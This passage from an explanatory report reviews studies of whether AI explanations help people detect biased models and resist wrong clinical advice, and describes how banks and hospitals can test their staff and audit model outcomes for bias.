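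The study shows more clearly that irrelevant detail changed what people did than that it changed how fair they thought the model was. The groups differed significantly only in their ratings of the model's fairness by race, which averaged 3.9 out of 7 in the baseline group and 4.8 in the other two. They did not differ significantly on its fairness by gender, its overall bias or its ethics. The participants were crowd workers predicting exam results, with no responsibility for the outcome. A loan officer might read more carefully, but few real models are as crude as this one, so a real bias would usually be harder to see.

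### Whether expertise helps

Data scientists also misread explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 of them at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a generalised additive model, the interpretable kind from the pneumonia study, and five used SHAP on a black box. The researchers had built six problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, so predicted income jumped at that age.

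The participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. Only four noticed the false ages, and only one noticed that three categories of government worker were the same. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw normal charts, while others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores on a chart for one person meant, and more than half did not understand them at all. About two-thirds rated the model above the midpoint for readiness to deploy, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the normal and rearranged charts.

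Participants expressed less confidence that the model was reasonable after the scrambling, but they did not carry that doubt into their decisions about deployment. Those with more years of machine learning experience gave lower ratings for deployment, as did those who read the charts more accurately. Participants who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, so experience and a more readable model both seem to help. However, none of the planted problems was a bias against a group of people, so the study cannot show how well data scientists would spot one.

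### Why readers miss a bias

The best-supported explanation is that people judge a model largely by whether they can see something unfair in it. Kaufman and colleagues found this pattern across six charts, and trust changed as expected when they altered either the chart or the model. They did not change people's perceptions directly, so the new charts could also have affected trust in other ways.

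Many readers also seem to check only whether an explanation mentions race or sex by name. The law students' answers and the difference between the gender and university versions of the loan model both support this. This shortcut can also lead readers to condemn a model unfairly. Some of Kaufman and colleagues' participants judged even the fairer model discriminatory because its charts listed sex and age.

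Goyal and colleagues suggest that an explanation also helps people rationalise a decision they might otherwise have questioned, and their participants' comments fit this. Before learning about the bias, one person who had seen the charts wrote of a woman from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college". Another, who already knew the model was biased, wrote that if it was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to". But nobody has tested rationalisation separately. The acceptance rate for women could also have fallen because a chart makes people defer to a model more often, whatever they think of its reasons.

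Correll and colleagues designed their screens around four ways to mislead with correct data: burying readers in detail, appealing to authority, selecting flattering facts, and encouraging wrong guesses about how the model works. Their experiment shows that the combination is persuasive, but not how much each part contributes. All three groups saw the name of the university, so the results do not show whether it mattered. Participants who saw the accuracy statistics gave a higher rating for racial fairness but did not show significantly more agreement. Agreement rose only when the graphs and similar candidates appeared as well.

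The reader's own position may affect trust more than the chart does. Kaufman and colleagues' participants trusted the loan model much more when they expected it to approve them, or agreed that it would be right to refuse them. This difference was 1.26 standard deviations, larger than any effect of chart design. It is only a correlation, and people who already trust a model may expect better treatment from it. Goyal and colleagues found no significant link between participants' gender and how fair they thought the model was, but people who trusted AI more at the outset rated the university version as fairer.

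### How to run a reader test

A bank or hospital can test its own staff with a model that it has deliberately made biased and will never use for real decisions. The bias should be one that could plausibly occur in its work. For example, a lender's test model might lower the scores of applicants from districts where most residents belong to one ethnic group. If the real screens don't display race or sex, the test screens shouldn't either, because the test would be too easy if staff could spot the bias by finding the word "race".

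The participants should be people who will rely on the explanations, such as loan officers or members of the model approval committee. All of them should see the applicants and the model's decisions, but only half should see the explanations. Without a group that sees no explanations, the bank can't tell whether the explanations helped, distracted people or had no effect. Both groups should review the same cases, and the same number of them, to avoid the flaw that weakens the parole study.

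Some people in each group should get a fair version of the model. Otherwise an explanation that makes readers suspicious of everything would look like a success. Suppose the bank gets these invented results:

| | Reported a bias in the biased model | Reported a bias in the fair model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| With the explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

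The explanation doubled the share of people who caught the bias, but it left them worse at telling the two models apart.

The main score should be whether readers detect the bias. The bank can first ask an open question, such as what would make the reader hesitate to approve the model, because asking about fairness would reveal the answer. Goyal and colleagues likewise did not mention fairness until participants had judged the first ten applicants. An answer should get full credit only if it identifies the right group or input, because a person can call an unfair model unfair for the wrong reason, as the law student in the bar exam study did.

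The bank should also record readers' decisions, since people may notice a bias and still follow the model. It can include applicants whom the biased model wrongly refuses and count how often readers overrule those refusals for each ethnic group. Ratings of satisfaction or clarity can help improve the layout, but they should not decide whether the explanation passes, because in the bar exam study the most satisfied group followed the most wrong predictions.

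Two more groups are worth adding if there are enough participants. The first sees a scrambled explanation, as in Kaur and colleagues' survey. If this group approves the model as often as the group shown the real explanation, readers are probably responding to the presence of a chart rather than its content. The second sees only the model's approval rates by ethnic group, without a chart. If this group detects the bias most often, the bank has found a simpler way to inform its staff.

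The test needs more people than many organisations expect. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise in detection from 30% to 60%, a bank needs about 40 people in each of the two groups that see the biased model. For a rise from 30% to 50%, it needs about 90 in each. Several hospitals could share a test to recruit enough people. A small test can still expose a serious weakness. If only 2 of 12 committee members find the planted bias, the detection rate among similar readers is probably below half, and the hospital should not rely on the committee to find a real bias.

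## Testing how clinicians act when the model is wrong

A clinician who works with a model has to decide for each patient whether to follow its advice. An explanation is useful if it helps her reject bad advice without making her ignore good advice. Researchers have tested this with hospital staff, primary care doctors, radiologists and dermatologists. Explanations helped in some trials but not in others.

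### Why trials must count right and wrong advice separately

Suppose a model's advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and adding an explanation raises doctors' acceptance of both right and wrong advice by ten percentage points. They then follow 8 more right recommendations (10% of 80) and 2 more wrong ones (10% of 20). Their accuracy will probably rise, so the explanation would look like a success in a trial that reported only accuracy. But the doctors are no better at telling good advice from bad, and a line of text urging them to accept all of the model's advice could have had the same effect.

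The balance depends on how often the advice is right:

extra right − extra wrong = *N* × [*a* × *r* − (1 − *a*) × *w*]

Here *N* is the number of patients, *a* is the share for whom the advice is right, and *r* and *w* are the rises in acceptance of right and wrong advice. If the advice is right only half the time for some group, 100 patients from that group get 5 more right recommendations and 5 more wrong ones, so the net gain is zero. An overall accuracy of 80% can hide such a group:

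| Patients | Advice right | Advice wrong | Extra right advice followed | Extra wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from the majority | 70 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 20 from a minority | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 8 | 2 |

The minority are a fifth of the patients, but they get half of the extra errors and an eighth of the extra benefit. Following a wrong recommendation may also do more harm than following a right one does good. If it does more than four times as much, the explanation makes care worse overall, even if clinicians follow eight more right recommendations for every two more wrong ones.

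Advice changes the result only if the doctor would have decided differently without it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two rates that Schemmer and colleagues developed. The adoption rate is how often doctors switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. The resistance rate is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Ideally, both would be close to 100%.

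Some trials can't show how clinicians act when the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow advice more often would have improved their results. Doctors can also do worse by using too little of a model's advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The language model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access evidently left much good advice unused.

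### The trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

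Each of the 457 clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. A ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a saliency map with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the researchers trained a model to predict age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its saliency map highlighted the bones, which lose density with age, and not the lungs. The map therefore correctly showed what the model relied on, and a clinician who understood it had good reason to ignore the prediction.

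Without help, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The table shows how much each kind of help changed this percentage, with the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data).

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with saliency map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
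| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with saliency map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions. The maps' apparent benefit with the standard model, 1.5 points, is also uncertain because the two intervals overlap so much.

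The biased predictions reduced accuracy mainly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have (lower specificity), according to The Hospitalist. Jabbour told the publication that the team had chosen maps with obvious faults and expected participants to notice them: "This was surprisingly not the case." She also said, in Michigan Engineering's account, that a clinician has to understand what an explanation shows. Many participants may not have been looking for a fault, since 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

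The trial was an online survey, and its participants were younger than average for their professions, with a median age of 34. Radiologists might have read the maps better. Participants always saw the unaided cases first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with the baseline, but not the comparison between the two randomised groups. Michigan Engineering presents the result as a warning to regulators who rely on clinicians to spot a model's faults. The FDA exemption based on this assumption does not cover software that analyses images, so the trial tested the assumption on software that is not exempt.

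### When a language model explains a diagnosis in prose

Prose explanations are easier to read than heat maps, which need interpreting. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two among lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights summarised it for health technology readers in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

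The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. The table shows how the AI's advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points, for four kinds of display.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
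| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each kind of explanation increased both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, and prose explanations increased them most. Compared with the bare prediction, prose raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, prose improves lay people's overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this study was right 83% of the time, so prose improved overall accuracy. It would have lowered accuracy in a group of patients for whom the AI was right only half the time.

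The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. Advice raised the share of correct first choices by 21.5 percentage points. The increase was 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 with a prose explanation, though the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice changed accuracy by no more than about 2 points in any format. Digital Health Insights describes clinicians as much more resistant than lay people to persuasion by the AI.

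This comparison makes the doctors look more resistant to wrong advice than the evidence can show. Without help, they named the right disease only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could change very few correct answers. Xu and colleagues also counted how many participants were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the AI was right. A doctor who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis but wrote down a different wrong one would still count as deferential, so this measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. The same problem affects the comparison with 320 medical students, more of whom counted as deferential. Prose did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without AI.

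Wrong suggestions from a model can mislead even very experienced doctors, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is higher than a hospital should accept, so the size of the fall may not carry over to practice.

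### Step-by-step reasons and lists of possible diagnoses

A trial with radiologists was more favourable to written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each received 20 cases. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a brief diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

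Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw the brief answer and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw the list. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasons help doctors judge whether the advice is right.

The figures for right and wrong advice support this conclusion less well. The table gives the share of cases in which radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis, or the top diagnosis on its list. The advice and the explanation were both right in the first column and both wrong in the second.

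| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown step-by-step reasons followed both right and wrong diagnoses about as often as those shown the brief answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasons contained errors, they followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, so the errors did not seem to deter them. The step-by-step format's advantage probably came partly from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it answered briefly. The format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but it made no significant difference in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

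The list format is the clearer warning, because a list of alternatives seems likely to encourage critical thinking, yet these radiologists followed its wrong top answer most of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that doctors who see five named options are less likely to think of a sixth. The comparison between formats is not exact, because GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong for 7 of the 20 cases in the list format and only 4 in the step-by-step format, and the extra cases may have been harder.

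Citations carry a similar risk. Chanda and colleagues had 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answer 16 written questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw a language model's advice and passages from its sources. They rated whether each passage supported the advice and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

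| | A cited passage seemed to support the advice | No cited passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice after a wrong first answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted wrong advice after a right first answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think such passages made wrong answers look well founded. However, they did not vary the citations at random, and the doctors rated the passages after seeing the advice, so doctors who were already convinced may have rated the sources more generously. The figures for wrong advice also rest on only 48 decisions. An experiment that paired the same wrong answer with different sources could show whether the citations themselves persuade doctors.

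### What differed where explanations helped

Explanations seem to help most when readers can check them against something in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with language-model explanations for questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an argument. Participants agreed with the AI's right answers 62.5% of the time when they saw only its prediction and 89.2% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations also raised the share of wrong answers they corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. However, the participants were not clinicians, and even with explanations they failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

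Senoner and colleagues' study of radiologists and lung lesions fits the same pattern, because the radiologists could compare the highlighted regions with the X-ray. But being able to look at the image is not enough. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In the Jabbour trial, clinicians could see that the highlighted area was outside the lungs, but they also had to realise what that implied about the prediction.

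*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained nothing significant. But in the Dratsch experiment, less experienced radiologists lost the most from wrong advice. If a hospital gives explanations only to junior staff because they benefit most, the explanations go to the people least able to catch an error.

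Some extra information persuades people without giving them a reason to change their minds. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 lay people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw a separate estimate from each source. When the two estimates agreed, seeing them made people follow the AI more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the estimates agreed. When the estimates conflicted, seeing them did not change people's decisions. A hospital could create the same problem by showing clinicians that a model's readings of a scan and of blood tests agree, without first checking that the model's advice is right more often when they do.

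### Making clinicians commit first, and other ways to slow them down

If advice anchors a doctor's thinking, the hospital can ask for her own diagnosis before showing her the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Among primary care doctors given prose explanations, the share who counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. With about 19 doctors in each combination of format and order, that difference is only three or four people. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, for doctors or for lay people. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that the team suggested having users give a hypothesis first and the AI then point out other conditions to consider.

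Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little when doctors saw them afterwards. Committing to an answer first may therefore protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them ignore good advice. It also doesn't guarantee protection. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study wrote down their own answers and examined every source before they could change anything, but they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one.

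Another approach is to give less direct advice so that doctors have to reason for themselves. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 US critical care doctors in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The doctors chose fluids and drugs for up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned them to see one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid.

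| What the doctors saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice significantly improved on doctors working alone, but doctors did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. Doctors often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a neighbouring treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. A trial that recorded only whether they accepted or rejected the advice would have missed this. The less direct formats did not prevent over-reliance. When the list of options to avoid wrongly included good treatments, doctors chose them in 4.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% for doctors working alone.

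Sivaraman and colleagues also found that the AI's recommendations looked better than the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but the AI's advantage was significantly smaller in some kinds of complex cases. Doctors most want help with those cases, so a hospital should not assume that the model's overall accuracy applies to the patients staff consult it about.

Training doctors about AI does not by itself solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined doctors whose training, according to MedPath, included how to evaluate a language model's output. Some saw advice with planted errors in three of six cases, and the rest saw error-free advice. The newsletter AI-Rx reports average accuracy of 73.3% for the first group and 84.9% for the second. If the whole gap came from the three faulty cases, the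 first group's accuracy on those cases was about 23 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without being enough.

Mishra and colleagues note that making people think before they accept advice reduces over-reliance but takes more effort. Because such steps slow doctors down, a hospital could reserve them for decisions that are hard to reverse, or for patients for whom the model is known to do worse.

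### How a hospital can run its own test

A hospital can test an explanation by recording each clinician's answer before and after they see the model's advice. It should randomly decide who also sees the explanation. The test needs many cases in which the advice is wrong, because the resistance rate counts only those in which the clinician was right at first. Chanda and colleagues collected 736 decisions, and only 48 met both conditions. The hospital can add cases in which the model is known to be wrong, but clinicians who see too many may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

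The hospital then has to weight the results by how often the model is right in practice. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 12 percentage points and lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 4. If the model is right for 80% of patients, doctors follow 9.6 more right recommendations and 0.8 fewer wrong ones per 100 patients. In a group where it is right only half the time, they follow 6 more right ones and 2 fewer wrong ones. Unlike the explanation that raised all acceptance by ten points, this one helps both groups. The hospital should still measure acceptance separately for each group, because staff may find errors harder to spot in patients they see less often.

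A test needs to observe what clinicians do, not just ask whether they trust the model. In research that Ghassemi presented in 2020, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from AI. The advice still influenced their decisions as much as it influenced the decisions of novices who trusted it, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

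## Testing the model's decisions for bias

Bias usually shows only across many cases, but a loan officer or doctor sees one at a time. A bank or hospital can look for bias with an outcome test, which doesn't require an explanation of the model. The tester chooses the groups, checks what the developers trained the model to predict, compares approvals and errors between groups, and estimates how much of any gap could be due to chance. If chance doesn't explain the whole gap, the tester looks for its cause and for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The tester repeats the comparison for as long as the model is in use.

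### Choosing the groups and checking the target

The tester should start with the characteristics that the law protects, such as race, sex and age, and add any others that matter locally, such as the language a patient speaks. She should also test combinations of these characteristics. Suppose a lender approves 70% of men and 50% of women in one ethnic group, and 50% of men and 70% of women in another, with equal numbers of applicants in all four groups. The overall approval rate is then 60% for men, for women and for each ethnic group, even though the rates for men and women differ by 20 points within each ethnic group.

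Each extra comparison between groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 comparisons at the usual 95% confidence level, testers should expect about one apparent gap even if the model treats every group alike. They should list the groups and measures in advance, and check any surprising gap on new data before acting on it.

Someone testing a model for bias also has to find out its target, the result that the developers trained it to predict. A loan model's target might be whether a borrower misses three payments, how much profit the borrower brings, or whether a loan officer approved similar people in the past. A model trained on past approvals will copy any prejudice in them, and it will look accurate to anyone who checks it against those approvals.

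### A health model that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case of a badly chosen prediction target. US hospitals and insurers were using a commercial model to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and easier access to appointments. The model did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more.

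Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, which automatically considered anyone with a score in the top 3% for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, so they had to be sicker to qualify. This happened because the score predicted the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The researchers estimated that choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

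An outcome test could have missed this too, because the model predicted cost about as accurately for Black patients as for white ones. A tester who compared predicted cost with actual cost would have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

A faithful explanation would not have revealed it either. Two patients might have the same illnesses, but one received $9,000 of care last year and the other received $6,000 because she could not take time off work for appointments. If the model predicts that each patient will cost the same this year as last year, a SHAP chart for the second patient divides the difference between her predicted $6,000 and the average patient's cost among inputs such as past bills, diagnoses and prescriptions. The bars add up correctly and every input looks medically sensible. But the chart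 only explains her predicted cost, so it has no bar for the difference between what she costs and what she needs.

The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84%, measured as the extra chronic illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score. A hospital could have caught the problem earlier by asking what the score predicted. Learning that it predicted future spending would have given the hospital a reason to check which patients get less care than they need.

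### Comparing approvals and errors

The invented loan model from the worked example approves anyone with at least two of three things: a steady income, a clean repayment record and a home in the favoured district. Suppose that 500 people from each of two groups, X and Y, apply, and that everyone with a steady income would repay and nobody else would. Suppose also that each group contains 300 good applicants, who would repay, and 200 who would default.

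| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 350 of 500 (70%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| Good applicants refused | 30 of 300 (10%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Applicants approved who would default | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 270 of 350 (77%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |

The approval rate for Y is 0.57 times the rate for X (40 ÷ 70), well below the 0.8 that US testers treat as a warning sign. This ratio alone does not prove unfairness, but the two groups are equally likely to repay, so a difference in risk does not explain it. Among applicants who would repay, the model refuses those from Y four times as often as those from X. Among applicants who would default, it approves 40% of those from X, compared with 10% of those from Y.

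The 120 good applicants refused in group Y and the 30 refused in group X all have the same record as the woman in the worked example: a steady income, a poor repayment history and a home outside the favoured district. The model treats people with the same record identically, and the harm comes from how many people in each group have this one.

The tester then has to allow for chance. If *a* is a group's approval rate and *n* the number of its applicants, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly

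(*a*_X − *a*_Y) ± 1.96 × √[ *a*_X(1 − *a*_X)/*n*_X + *a*_Y(1 − *a*_Y)/*n*_Y ]

With 500 people per group, the confidence interval for the 30-point gap runs from about 24 to 36 points. With 20 per group, it runs from about 1 to 59, so the true gap could be tiny or very large. Error rates are even less certain because they are calculated from only some of the applicants. A sample of 20 contains about 12 good applicants, too few to keep the interval for the gap in wrongful refusals from including zero. A small hospital that finds "no significant difference" for a group of 20 patients has therefore learned almost nothing about how the model treats them.

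### Using an explanation to find the cause

Once the tester has found a gap, an explanation can help her find its source. In the loan example, she can average each input's SHAP contribution over each group. District contributes +6 points on average in X and −6 in Y, while income and repayment average zero in both, so district accounts for the whole 12-point gap in average score. She must measure the contributions in both groups against the same people, here all applicants. If she measured each group only against its own members, every input would average zero and the averages would not show the source of the gap.

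She can confirm the finding by giving applicants in Y the same mix of districts as those in X and rerunning the model. Approvals in Y rise to 70%, which closes the gap. She still needs repayment records to find out whether district predicts repayment.

Real credit models have hundreds of related inputs, which makes the cause harder to find. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested how well explanation tools work on such models. They worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, and used credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017 for a representative sample of Americans. Seven technology companies applied their tools to the same set of models, ranging from a logistic regression to a large neural network, and the researchers also tested open-source tools such as LIME and SHAP.

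Some tools reliably found inputs behind the gaps between groups. When the researchers made those inputs equally common in both groups, the gaps shrank considerably. These tools mostly agreed once the researchers combined closely related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Other tools did no better than picking inputs at random, and the difference between good and bad tools was larger for complex models. A lender should therefore test its own tool against random inputs before acting on the results. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) also discusses validating an explanation technique in the setting where a lender uses it.

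The study could rank the tools but not show that any of them had found the true causes, because nobody knows these causes in real data. Its models were also less refined than the ones lenders use.

### Looking for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

The obvious remedy is to remove the input that causes the gap. The result depends on what else changes with it:

| Loan model | Approved, X and Y | Good applicants refused, X and Y | Correct decisions |
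|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% and 40% | 10% and 40% | 75% |
| Without district, cut-off still 60 | 30% and 30% | 50% and 50% | 70% |
| Without district, cut-off lowered to 50 | 60% and 60% | 0% and 0% | 100% |

Removing district without changing the cut-off closes the gap by making both groups worse off. Lowering the cut-off as well makes the model approve everyone with a steady income and nobody else. This result is perfect because the example assumes that income alone determines who repays, and no real lender will get a result like it. But the table shows why a lender should adjust the whole model instead of just deleting an input.

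The lending study found the same on real data. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report in a shorter paper of the same name that two of the proposed remedies dropped the inputs most closely related to the gap. This did not significantly improve fairness, and it made the predictions significantly worse. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the remaining inputs can carry much of the information that was removed.

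Automated searches did better. In one method, which the researchers built themselves, training minimises a total of the form

prediction error + *λ* × gap between groups

where *λ* sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller gap. Training the model again with different values of *λ* produces a menu of models to choose from. Another method also trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and adjusts the first until the guesses fail. These searches still worked on new data with a different mix of applicants, although none was best for every model and every measure of fairness.

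The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler remedy, because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some inputs, so the companies could not make full use of their knowledge of lending. A lender that knows what an input means can sometimes replace it with a better one. Many lenders, for example, use the ratio of debt to income instead of income alone. Automated searches also raise a legal question, because some use race or sex during training. One company avoided this by generating many alternative models without that information, so that a separate team could compare their results by group.

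Knowing the main inputs was also of limited help to refused applicants. Blattner and Spiess used the tools to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the tools suggested an average of 8 changes, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. For boosted trees, they suggested an average of 62, and only 36% would have been approved. Some of these applicants were far from the cut-off, so the figures may be better for people who narrowly missed it.

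### Missing groups, unknown outcomes and conflicting measures

Many lenders do not know an applicant's race or sex because US rules generally stop them from asking, except for mortgages, where they have to collect the information. Testers often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, and errors in these estimates can make a model appear more or less biased than it is.

Suppose the estimate puts 20% of each group in the loan example into the wrong group. If the mistakes are random, each estimated group includes some members of the other, and the 30-point gap appears as 18 points. Now suppose the tester instead assigns everyone in the favoured district to X and everyone else to Y. She again misplaces 20% of each group, but the gap appears as 50 points because she is comparing districts rather than groups. The tester therefore needs to know both how often the estimate is wrong and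 whether its mistakes are related to the model's inputs. Ideally, she would find out by asking a sample of applicants to state their group voluntarily.

A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the loan example, it would see the approval rates and the repayment of approved loans, but it could not count the 120 good applicants it turned down in Y. It has three partial ways round this:

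- It can compare defaults among approved borrowers. Here 23% of those in X default and 10% of those in Y, which suggests that the model holds Y to a higher standard. The sign is not conclusive, because the averages can also differ when one group simply has more applicants far above a shared cut-off.
- It can check whether refused applicants repaid similar loans from other lenders. This leaves out people whom every lender refused.
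- It can lend to a small random sample of the people the model refuses. Of 50 such applicants from Y, about 20 would repay, compared with about 10 of 50 from X. This is the most direct evidence, and the bank pays for it in defaults.

Even with complete data, the tester may have to choose between measures of fairness. In the loan example, both groups are equally likely to repay, so a good enough model could satisfy all of them. Suppose instead that 60% of X and 40% of Y would repay, and that a different model refuses 10% of the applicants who would repay and approves 20% of those who would not, in each group. It approves 62% of X and 48% of Y. Among approved borrowers, 87% of X repay but only 75% of Y. The model's error rates are equal across the groups, but its approval rates and the repayment rates among approved borrowers are not. Equalizing either of these would make the error rates unequal.

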